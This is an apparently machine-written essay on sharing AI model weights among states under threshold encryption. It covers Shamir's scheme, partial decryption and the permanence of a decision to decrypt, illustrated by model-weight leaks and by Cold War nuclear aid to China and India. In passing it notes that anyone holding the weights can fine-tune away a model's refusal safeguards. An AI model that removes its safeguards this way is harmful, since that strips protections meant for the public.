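# Irreversibility of Threshold Decryption of Shared AI Model Weights

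## Encrypted weights, key shares and the quorum that opens them

In threshold decryption, several parties each hold a share of a secret key, and the encrypted data can be read only when an agreed number of them, the quorum, cooperate. Cryptographers have had the basic tool since 1979. A much newer idea is to use it for advanced AI models. Several states would jointly hold a model in encrypted form, so that none could use it secretly or withhold it from the others.

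The quorum controls when the weights are decrypted, but not what happens to them afterward. Whoever receives the decrypted weights can copy them like any other file, so the value of the arrangement depends on how much that copying matters.

### What the weights are

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and a very long list of numbers used in them, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by adjusting each one in small steps until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. The weights then stay fixed. Running the finished model, called inference, means putting an input through the calculations to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

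Mistral Large 4 shows how large a set of model weights can be. The French company Mistral put the weights online for anyone to download on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, of which only 52 billion are active at once, according to the technical documentation as reported in menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. Most are inactive because the model is a mixture of experts, with 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step of the calculation uses only four of them plus a shared one. The others must stay available because the next token may require them.

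At two bytes per number, a common format, 1,050 billion parameters fill 2.1 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte or half a byte loses some quality but shrinks the file to about one terabyte or half a terabyte. Some open models are larger, such as *Kimi K3* from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Files of this size are manageable, since a 10-gigabit line moves 2.1 terabytes in 28 minutes. Running the model takes more hardware than storing it, though perhaps less than one would guess. All the examples in Mistral's model card use eight graphics processors, about what one server holds.

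RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, explains why a defender should concentrate on protecting the weights rather than the training data or the architecture. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, data and algorithmic skill, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who obtains the weights avoids that expense and needs only knowledge of the architecture and chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees must know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. At these 2024 figures, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

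RAND also considers the weights easier to guard than the rest. Terabytes are harder to copy unnoticed than a page of design details, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

### A short key for a very long file

Symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock data, is the ordinary way to protect a file of model weights. A strong key for AES, the standard cipher, is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, however large the file. The encrypted weights can then be stored almost anywhere. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes a file format for distributing encrypted models, assumes an adversary who has the entire file and may copy, inspect and attack it with any available tool. Recovering anything useful without the key should be computationally infeasible.

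*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), on guarding models inside small devices, also concedes that the encrypted model is easy to obtain and that security depends on the key. It adds two points that matter for a model shared by several states. First, if the cipher is poorly chosen, an attacker who cannot read the file can still flip bits in it, watch how the model's outputs change, and perhaps work back to the weights. Authenticated encryption prevents this by attaching a check value, so that the software rejects any altered file. Second, encryption does not stop anyone from deleting or withholding the file. A state with a share of the key but no copy of the encrypted weights depends on whoever keeps them. Each member therefore needs its own copy to protect against a cutoff, and storing a few terabytes is cheap.

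Once the weights are encrypted, what remains is to protect the 32-byte key. *CryptoTensors* assumes a trustworthy service that hands out keys and treats protecting that service as out of scope. This is reasonable for a company guarding its own product, but for a group of states that distrust one another, the central problem is who runs the service.

### Shamir's scheme

Encrypting the key under a second key leaves the second key to protect. Adi Shamir proposed a different method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which he introduced with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks are impractical for this. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock that each of the other six can open, and no two groups of five can share such a lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, one for every possible group of five. Each scientist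 must carry 252 keys, one for every group of five that leaves him out.

Shamir's replacement divides a secret into n shares. Any t of them are enough to compute the secret easily, but with only t − 1, every possible value remains equally likely. Such a scheme is usually called t-of-n.

The geometry behind it is simple. Two points fix a straight line, while one point leaves the line free to tilt any way at all. So for a 2-of-3 scheme, hide the secret as the height of a line at x = 0 and give each holder one other point on the line. Let the secret be 7, choose the slope at random (here 3), and do all arithmetic modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10. Holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which leaves 2. Holder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which leaves 5. Any two of them can find the slope and step back to zero:

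| Holders | Slope of the line | Height at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 mod 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 mod 11 |
| 1 and 3 | (5 − 10) / 2 = −5/2 = 6/2 = 3 mod 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Suppose holder 1 tries to recover the secret alone. She knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the eleven candidates fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer drew the slope at random from the same eleven numbers, every candidate is as likely as it was before she saw her share. More computing power does not help her, because her share alone gives no information about the secret.

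This depends on using remainders. With ordinary whole numbers, holder 2 would have received 13, which equals the secret plus twice the slope, so he would know that the secret was odd.

A larger quorum of t shares needs a polynomial of degree t − 1, which t points determine and t − 1 points do not. For a real key, the dealer must either replace 11 with a prime larger than the key or cut the key into blocks and share each one separately. Each share is no longer than the key, so a state's share of the key to a two-terabyte model would fit on a slip of paper.

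The choice of t is a political decision. If any t of the n holders can open the file, any n − t + 1 of them can block the opening by refusing, and the group can lose up to n − t shares to accident or sabotage and still be able to open the file.

| Scheme | Needed to open | Enough to block | Shares that may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
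| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and he saw that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group. He also noted that the group can replace all its shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. A thief cannot then combine shares stolen before the change with shares stolen after it to recover the secret.

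The basic scheme has no defence against a holder who submits a false share. If holder 1 submits 9 instead of 10, she and holder 2 reconstruct 5 instead of 7. Authenticated encryption will reject the wrong key, but two holders by themselves cannot tell which of them cheated.

### Opening the file without rebuilding the key

The obvious way to use the shares is to bring t of them together, compute the key and decrypt. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques electronically. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which assembles the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys its temporary copy of the key. The machine holds no secret between uses, but it holds the whole key while signing, so everybody has to trust that it deletes the key afterwards.

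Cryptographers have since found ways to avoid that moment. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted data and passes on only the result, a partial decryption. Combining t of these recovers the data without reconstructing the key.

The ElGamal public-key system shows how this can work, with the same small numbers. Arithmetic is now modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents work modulo 11. The secret key is 7 as before, and the public key, which anybody may know, is 2⁷ = 128, or 13 modulo 23. To encrypt the message 5, a sender picks a random number, say 3, and publishes two numbers. The first is 2³ = 8. The second is the message multiplied by a mask, 13³ = 12, which gives 60, or 14. The owner of the secret key could recompute the mask as 8⁷ = 12 and divide by it to recover the message.

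Holders 1 and 2 can find the mask although neither knows the secret key, 7. Each raises 8 to the power of their own share, which gives the partial decryptions 8¹⁰ = 3 for holder 1 and 8² = 18 for holder 2. On the line, the height at zero is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2 (20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11). Because the shares are exponents, the holders combine their results by squaring the first and dividing by the second. This gives the mask, 9 / 18 = 12, and dividing by the mask gives the message, 14 / 12 = 5. With numbers this small, it is easy to work out holder 1's share from her partial decryption, 3, but there is no known way for ordinary computers to do so in a practical amount of time with numbers of realistic length.

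Working systems use this pattern with other kinds of encryption. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) defines a t-of-n version for homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites jointly fit a survival model to lymphoma data. Each site contributes to the public key and keeps its own secret share, so no dealer ever knows the full secret key. Decrypting a result requires a partial decryption from every site (n-of-n). The fitted coefficients matched those calculated on unencrypted data to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹².

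The sites there opened a handful of totals, whereas a quorum for a shared AI model would open the model itself. The natural design encrypts the weights under the 32-byte file key, encrypts that file key under the states' joint public key, and has the quorum decrypt the file key. Partial decryption keeps the joint secret divided, so a vote to open one model does not open the next one. A rebuilt key would open everything that the group had ever encrypted under it. For the model that the quorum did vote to open, both methods leave somebody holding readable weights.

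### The two fears, and the state of the idea

A state that can use another country's model only by sending requests to machines abroad fears that the supplier will cut it off. The supplier fears that a model it hands over will spread to people it would not have chosen. Releasing the weights publicly addresses only the user's worry. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral's release as a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. In CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". A quorum seems to offer a compromise, because the recipient belongs to the group that can open the file but cannot open it alone. Under a 6-of-9 rule, however, a state facing a cutoff must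 still find five other members willing to open the weights with it.

No scheme that requires a quorum to decrypt shared model weights appears to exist. The clearest proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding states would build it together: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights, distribute parts to the founders and allow decryption only when two-thirds of them agree. The main purpose is to stop the United States, which would host half the computing, from seizing the finished system. The proposal is a work in progress, and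 its author expects its specifics to be wrong.

It is unclear whether the "parts" are pieces of the encrypted file or shares of a key, but only key shares fit the voting rule easily. If each founder held one ninth of the file and nobody kept a duplicate, all nine would have to agree to reassemble it. A two-thirds vote among nine founders corresponds to a 6-of-9 sharing of the key.

Nine equal key shares fit poorly with the rest of the plan. Releasing weights counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a release with its 52% of the votes. But equal shares would not let it block decryption, since any six of the other eight holders could open the file. Shamir's paper describes a fix, in which a company's president gets more shares than its junior executives. If the United States held four shares and the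 others one each, with a quorum of nine out of twelve shares, the eight others together would fall one share short, and the United States would need five partners.

The harder gap is in daily use. The proposal provides for a vote on decryption, but the model's owners would use it every day, and ordinary inference needs unencrypted weights in the chips' memory. Between votes, some machine would have to run a model that no member was allowed to read.

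## Why a decryption cannot be taken back

The quorum could do without such a machine by voting once to open the weights and giving members readable copies to run as they like. No later vote can undo that. The argument has four premises:

1. The quorum's vote produces plaintext weights, meaning weights in readable form.
2. Whoever holds plaintext weights can copy them cheaply and without leaving a trace.
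3. Nothing the quorum does afterward can find or erase every copy.
4. Whoever holds a copy can run it without anybody's permission.

If all four premises are true, states that decrypt a model cannot reverse the decision. But the premises are not equally firm, because the first depends on how the states design their scheme and the fourth leaves out the chips needed to run a copy.

### What the vote produces

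Partial decryption keeps the secret key divided, but it does not protect the weights. When several holders sign a contract with a divided key, nobody can recover the key from the signature they produce, but when they decrypt a file, they produce what the key was protecting. In the ElGamal example, this was the message, 5. For a shared model, it would be the file key, which lets the recipient read every weight.

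Refreshing the shares does not change this. Shamir saw that a group can replace its shares without changing the secret. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, worked out how the holders can do this among themselves every day or every week, with no dealer. Each holder draws a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's point, and then adds all the values it receives to its own share. The updates are all zero at x = 0, so their sum is too, and it leaves the secret alone. In the 2-of-3 example, suppose the updates add up to 4x modulo 11:

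| Holder | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 14, which is 3 mod 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 12, which is 1 mod 11 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, and any two of them still give 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and later holder 2's new share, also 10, would compute the wrong secret, 10.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the shares are never refreshed, a thief has all five years to break into enough holders, but with a weekly refresh the thief has only one week. A group could also expel a member by leaving it out of the next refresh. The holders have to erase their old shares, since a quorum of old shares would still open the file.

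These measures protect only what is still encrypted. If the quorum refreshed its shares an hour after decrypting a model, it would protect the encrypted file, but the recipient could keep using the decrypted copy. The supplier also cannot change the weights the way one changes a stolen password. Herzberg and colleagues designed their scheme partly for secrets that their owner cannot easily replace, such as the formula for Coca-Cola, and model weights are such a secret. The supplier can train a new model, but the old one will still work as well as before.

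There is one way to avoid the first premise. Herzberg and colleagues mention that holders can use their shares to compute a function together, many times over, without ever combining them. If that function were the model itself, a quorum could vote to have a question answered and, unlike with decryption, the weights would stay secret. Whether this works for a very large model depends mostly on the resources it requires.

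### How cheap a copy is

A 10-gigabit line carries a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, and an ordinary 100-megabit connection needs about 22 hours.

Whether copying is noticed depends on who monitors the network. RAND's point that terabytes are hard to move unnoticed applies to an owner monitoring its own network for theft. After a transfer, the recipient runs the network and keeps the logs. An employee who smuggled the file out of the recipient's data centre might still set off an alarm there, but the supplier would find out only if the recipient chose to disclose it.

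The best-known leak of restricted model weights is that of LLaMA, a language model Meta announced on 24 February 2023. According to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta granted access case by case to researchers and to people in government and civil society, under a licence for non-commercial research. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent on the message board 4chan, which let people download the weights from one another instead of from a central server. Meta did not deny the leak when VICE asked about it. The largest version has 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a 10-gigabit line can transfer in under two minutes.

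Meta then tried to remove the copies it could find. At its request, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, took some down. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing software, about a program that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in that program's network, most of them copies made by other users. Neither step could remove the files already on people's computers. That June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that the full model had become available within days to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2023).

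A government would probably guard a model more carefully than the wide circle of researchers with access to LLaMA did, if only because sharing it would give up an advantage. The LLaMA leak is therefore a poor guide to how often states would leak, though it is a better guide to the kind of person who leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. LLaMA apparently leaked through somebody with approved access, and threshold encryption does not protect against a person to whom the quorum has given the plaintext.

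### Getting every copy back

Microsoft had a better chance than Meta of recalling a model, because it acted quickly and had full control of the original page, but it was still too late. In April 2024 its researchers published the weights of a model named WizardLM 2 and withdrew them a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere.

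Nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Removing a model from the main hosting sites is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the report. Removal would not affect a state that keeps the file on its own disks.

A transfer to a single state is in one respect easier to reverse than a public release, because the quorum knows whom to ask for proof of deletion. The recipient can delete a file while an observer watches, but it cannot prove that this was the only copy. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares the problem to lending someone a locked safe. A borrower who never had the key can prove that he has given up the contents by returning the safe. Returning an encrypted file proves nothing, since the borrower may have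 kept an identical copy.

Broadbent and Islam then show that quantum physics offers a way around this, because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

- The sender, Alice, encodes random bits in quantum particles. For each particle she chooses at random between two ways of encoding the bit. Reading a particle in the matching way gives the bit; reading it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.
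- The bits that she encoded in the first way supply a mask that hides the message. The bits that she encoded in the second way serve as a test.
- To delete the message, the recipient, Bob, reads every particle in the second way. This gives him the correct test bits and destroys the bits behind the mask. He sends all his results to Alice as an ordinary string of bits.
- Alice checks the test positions. Bob does not know which positions these are, so he cannot pass the check while sparing the rest.

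Once Bob has passed the deletion check, he can no longer recover the message even if he learns the key. But he must produce his proof before he gets the key, because with both the ciphertext and the key he could read the message without disturbing the particles, then delete them and still pass.

For shared weights, the quorum could, in principle, put only the 32-byte file key, rather than terabytes of weights, into a quantum ciphertext with certified deletion and give it to a member in advance. If the quorum later changed its mind, the member could delete the ciphertext and prove that it had given up its chance to open the model. This would require Broadbent and Islam's scheme to stay secure as a component of a larger one, a question they leave open. Later researchers extended certified deletion to public-key and homomorphic encryption, as *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*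 (2022) recounts, but the recipient still proves only that it has deleted a ciphertext. After decryption the weights are ordinary numbers, and the recipient can copy them before deleting anything.

With quantum copy protection, a supplier would hand over a program as a quantum state that the user can run but not copy. This could protect a model only if the recipient never received the weights in any other form and had a quantum computer capable of running it. No such computer exists, and the chips that run today's models need the weights as ordinary data, which anyone can copy.

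A supplier that cannot take its weights back can still try to trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different version. The leaked LLaMA file carried an identifier of the person who leaked it, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, yet the torrent stayed up. Such a watermark might deter a government from passing the model to others, but it would do little against a government that ran the model secretly in its own buildings, where no outsider would see the file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin as a research priority, so suppliers should not yet count on having them.

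Inspectors could search the recipient's data centres, but a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a recipient can encrypt its copy under its own key so that the file looks like random data. With luck, inspectors can find a copy, but they cannot establish that none exists. The nuclear know-how that suppliers gave China and India poses the same problem. Data centres are much harder to hide than drives, so inspectors would do better to look for the machines that run a model than for the model itself.

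### Running a copy without permission

A supplier can attach conditions to its weights, as Meta did when it forbade military use of the later Llama models. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described building ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). They built it despite licence terms that explicitly ruled out such uses (The Decoder, *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, discusses ChatBIT as an example of how hard such bans are to enforce after release. The evidence is a research paper, which does not show whether soldiers ever used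 the tool.

Researchers at Stanford University, by contrast, held back the weights of Alpaca, a model they had built on LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Terms of use restrain people who want to comply with them. A treaty among the members of a quorum would be a stronger restraint than a software licence, since a state that breached it could lose its allies, but the other members would first have to notice the breach.

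Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Training it on harmful examples can stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such safeguards as much easier to remove when the user has the weights. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but a supplier that has handed over the weights can only offer a new version, and a recipient that prefers the flawed version can keep using it.

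### Chips as a brake

A holder of the decrypted weights still needs chips to run the model, and other states may be able to deny it those chips. How much this limits the holder depends on how many chips it needs.

Mistral Large 4's weights, for example, take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. They fit on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes and fit on eight older H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes in total. The remaining memory is for the conversations in progress. Running the model therefore requires at least one server, which costs some hundreds of thousands of dollars.

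How much work one server can do is a rougher estimate. To produce each token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory. Only 52 billion parameters are active for any one user, but different users' requests activate different experts, so suppose that every step reads all 525 gigabytes. Eight H100s together read about 27 terabytes per second, enough for about 50 steps. With 50 users at a time, each step yields 50 tokens, or 2,500 tokens per second in all. Real servers fall short of such ceilings. At a fifth of it, the server would produce 500 tokens per second, or 43 million per day. Three invented cases show what that means:

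| Users | Tokens per user per day | Servers needed | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency of 1,000 people | 40,000 | 1 | 8 |
| A civil service of 100,000 | 40,000 | 93 | 744 |
| A population of 50 million | 10,000 | about 11,600 | about 93,000 |

Denying chips could stop a country from offering the model to its whole population, but it would hardly stop one agency from using it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the supplier fears. A chip shortage gives some protection against huge numbers of AI agents attacking computer networks around the clock, but almost none against a small team using the model to design a weapon.

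Denying the recipient chips also works slowly, because it keeps the chips it already has, and a state that expects trouble will buy them before it asks for the weights. The quorum does not control the chip supply, and the governments and companies that do may not belong to it. An embargo would also hurt the recipient's hospitals and universities. The holder can reduce the hardware it needs by storing the weights in fewer bits or by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of the larger one. After the LLaMA leak, users ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100 chip and the 13-billion version on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

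A later chip embargo most constrains states that have hardly any chips, but these states also gain the least from having the weights. If a state already has a few hundred chips, the embargo limits how widely it can use the model, but the fourth premise otherwise holds.

### What permanence costs

The permanence of decryption matters because the members of a quorum will not know how their decision will turn out. They may discover a year later that the model can do something dangerous that no test had revealed, or that the recipient has a new government they would never have given the weights to.

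Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a choice of this kind about land. Somebody who leaves a wilderness alone can still develop it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but developing it now is irreversible. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, and not about risk, should count it.

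As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that access to a model is worth 10 to the group and that there is a 20% chance of discovering a danger later. The danger would mean a loss of 100 if the weights are out for good, but only 5 if the group can stop access.

| | Benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent release | 10 | 20% of 100 = 20 | −10 |
| Access that the group can stop | 10 | 20% of 5 = 1 | 9 |

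The model and the danger are the same in both rows. The whole difference of 19 comes from being able to stop.

The result depends on the assumptions. Permanent release breaks even when the chance of danger is 10%. At 5%, it is worth 5, while access that the group can stop is worth 9.75. These figures assume that the recipient values both arrangements equally, but a state that fears a cutoff will value stoppable access less. Still, at a 5% chance of danger, the benefit of stoppable access would have to fall from 10 to below 5.25 before permanent release was worth more.

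The group must also notice the danger in time. If it notices only half the time, the expected loss from stoppable access rises from 1 to 10.5, and the net value of that access falls to −0.5. That is still better than −10, but the ability to stop access is worth much less to a group that does not monitor how people use the model.

The quorum could instead keep the weights encrypted and wait. If waiting alone revealed whether the model was dangerous, the quorum would open it only in the 80% of cases in which it was safe, for an average value of 8. If it could not learn more, its best choice would be never to open the model, for a value of 0. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 8. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. This assumption fits AI models badly, because people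 learn much of what a model can do by using it. A quorum that leaves the file sealed for a year may know little more at the end of it, so waiting may be worth little. Access that the group can stop avoids this problem, because members learn from using the model while they can still act on what they find.

The loss of 100 should include only the harm that this decryption adds to what would have happened anyway, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as capable, the additional loss might be 10. Permanent release would then be worth 8, close enough to 9 that saving the members the trouble of a shared system could make release the better choice. The loss also falls as newer models overtake the old one. A quorum that judged every model this way could still go wrong, because small additional risks that are each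 acceptable can add up to a large one over successive releases.

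## Nuclear help to China and India that could not be withdrawn

Governments made similar decisions about nuclear technology in the 1950s, and some later tried to reverse them. The Soviet Union helped China work towards an atomic bomb, then withdrew its experts. Canada built India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and ended cooperation after India used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion. Both countries could stop giving help but could not take back what they had already given.

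### The Soviet Union and China

On 15 January 1955, China committed to building an atomic bomb, according to NSI (2021), an American research consultancy. Soviet help was then officially for peaceful purposes and included a research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator for nuclear experiments) and training for Chinese scientists. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use newly opened Chinese archives to argue that Mao Zedong meant from the outset to build a weapons programme on this help. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to help with weapons only in 1957, after rivals had tried to remove him and Mao had taken his side.

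The Soviet Union and China signed a defence technology agreement on 15 October 1957. The Soviets promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas needed to start the enrichment plant. They also promised missiles and help with designing a test site. Much of this arrived. Trains carrying missiles and related equipment reached the Chinese border that December, and 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to handle them by the following July. Estimates of the number of Soviet specialists who worked on the nuclear programme range from 640 to more than 1,000. One Soviet team taught at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, whose former head said that its number of nuclear specialists grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years.

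The most important item for China's first bomb was an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west of the country. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90%. The plant would pump a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules containing uranium-235 cross slightly faster. According to Zhang (2017), *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, the Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to supply equipment it had just retired. Construction began in the spring of 1958.

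The Soviet Union never gave China all of its nuclear and missile knowledge. Soviet weapons scientists who lectured in China could discuss only a bomb designed in 1951, and only the parts of it they had worked on. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design. A general who went to train missile crews in 1959 was ordered to discuss only equipment that China had already received.

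Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Jinmen without consulting the Soviet Union. The sample bomb sat under guard in a sealed railway car for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership explained the delay in a letter to its Chinese counterpart, available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). The leadership wrote that Western governments might wreck the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban if they learned of the transfer. It put off the decision, arguing that China would need the design data only once it had fissile material, which would take at least two years. Until then Soviet experts would keep helping China produce that material.

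In hindsight, the Soviet Union withheld the wrong part. Fissile material is the hardest part of a first bomb to obtain, yet the Soviet Union kept helping to build the plant at Lanzhou that would produce it, while refusing to supply a part that China could more easily work out for itself. The refusal also served as a warning. Zhang reports that the Chinese ministry in charge hurried construction at Lanzhou so that its engineers could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. Workers finished the main building on 18 December 1959 and installed the first group of machines nine days later.

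Soviet experts left China in the summer of 1960, and all those in the nuclear industry had gone home by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them. Chinese teams pieced together shredded Soviet documents, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*.

The withdrawal did real damage. Of 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete in September 1960, Shen and Xia report, and nine others shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to begin a project again from scratch. But the damage varied with how far each part had got:

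| Part of the programme | State in August 1960 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scientists and engineers | Thousands, in China | They stayed |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Building complete, most equipment delivered | 90% enriched uranium from January 1964 |
| Uranium gas to feed the plant | Moscow had refused the production method in June | China devised its own and made 18.5 tons by October 1963 |
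| Plutonium reactor at Jiuquan | Civil engineering only just begun | Postponed in favour of Lanzhou; first ran in October 1966 |
| Sample bomb and design data | Never sent | China exploded a bomb of its own design on 16 October 1964 |

In July 1959 the Chinese leadership planned to spend eight years on the bomb, but it took a little over five. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to hold back the sample bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the project and left the Soviet Union without leverage.

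This case is evidence of irreversibility only to the extent that Soviet help mattered. If China would have had its bomb in 1964 anyway, the Soviet withdrawal failed for a reason unrelated to whether the help could be taken back. Shen and Xia think that the 1964 test could not have succeeded without the six Sino-Soviet nuclear agreements. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* takes nearly the opposite view, that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term, and lists Soviet promises that Moscow kept vaguely or not at all. The Lanzhou record favours Shen and Xia. Soviet-supplied machines enriched the uranium for the first bomb, while the reactor, which had received little Soviet help beyond groundwork, came two years later. That gap somewhat overstates the value of the help, since China had put Lanzhou first.

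### Canada, the United States and India

India's reactor resulted from a policy of openness. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Over the following years, the United States and other suppliers offered dozens of countries research reactors and training in exchange for promises of peaceful use.

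Canada agreed in 1956 to build a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and the reactor was named CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor, U.S." India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it. Any such reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device that contained some of it. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and so denied that it had broken its promise.

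Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the explosion and ended it permanently two years later. The CIRUS reactor kept running until the end of 2010, more than 36 years after the explosion, apart from a long stop for repairs. India could make the natural-uranium fuel itself, and the reactor did not burn its heavy water, which needed only small top-ups. Canadian engineers had also been helping to build two power reactors in Rajasthan. India finished the second one without them, years late, and then built more to a design derived from the Canadian one.

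The Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, gave its supplier more leverage. Its two reactors, which General Electric built and which started up in 1969, ran on enriched uranium that India could not then produce. A 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply the fuel for 30 years. In 1978 Congress passed a law that barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and India refused to do so. President Jimmy Carter pushed one more shipment through in 1980, over the regulator's objections and with a two-vote margin in the Senate. Two years later the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur stayed open, and India did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

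A reactor uses up its enriched fuel, so a supplier can shut it down by stopping deliveries. Canada could not withdraw its help this way once India's engineers knew how to build and run a reactor and make its fuel. Hosted access to an AI model, where the user sends requests to somebody else's machines, is like the fuel because every answer is a new delivery. Plaintext weights are closer to the know-how because the recipient can keep using them without the supplier.

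Tarapur also shows that withholding a consumable works only while no other supplier will sell it. The main suppliers had learned this from India's 1974 nuclear explosion and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. A host that cuts off a user of its AI model has the same problem if the user can switch to a comparable model elsewhere.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

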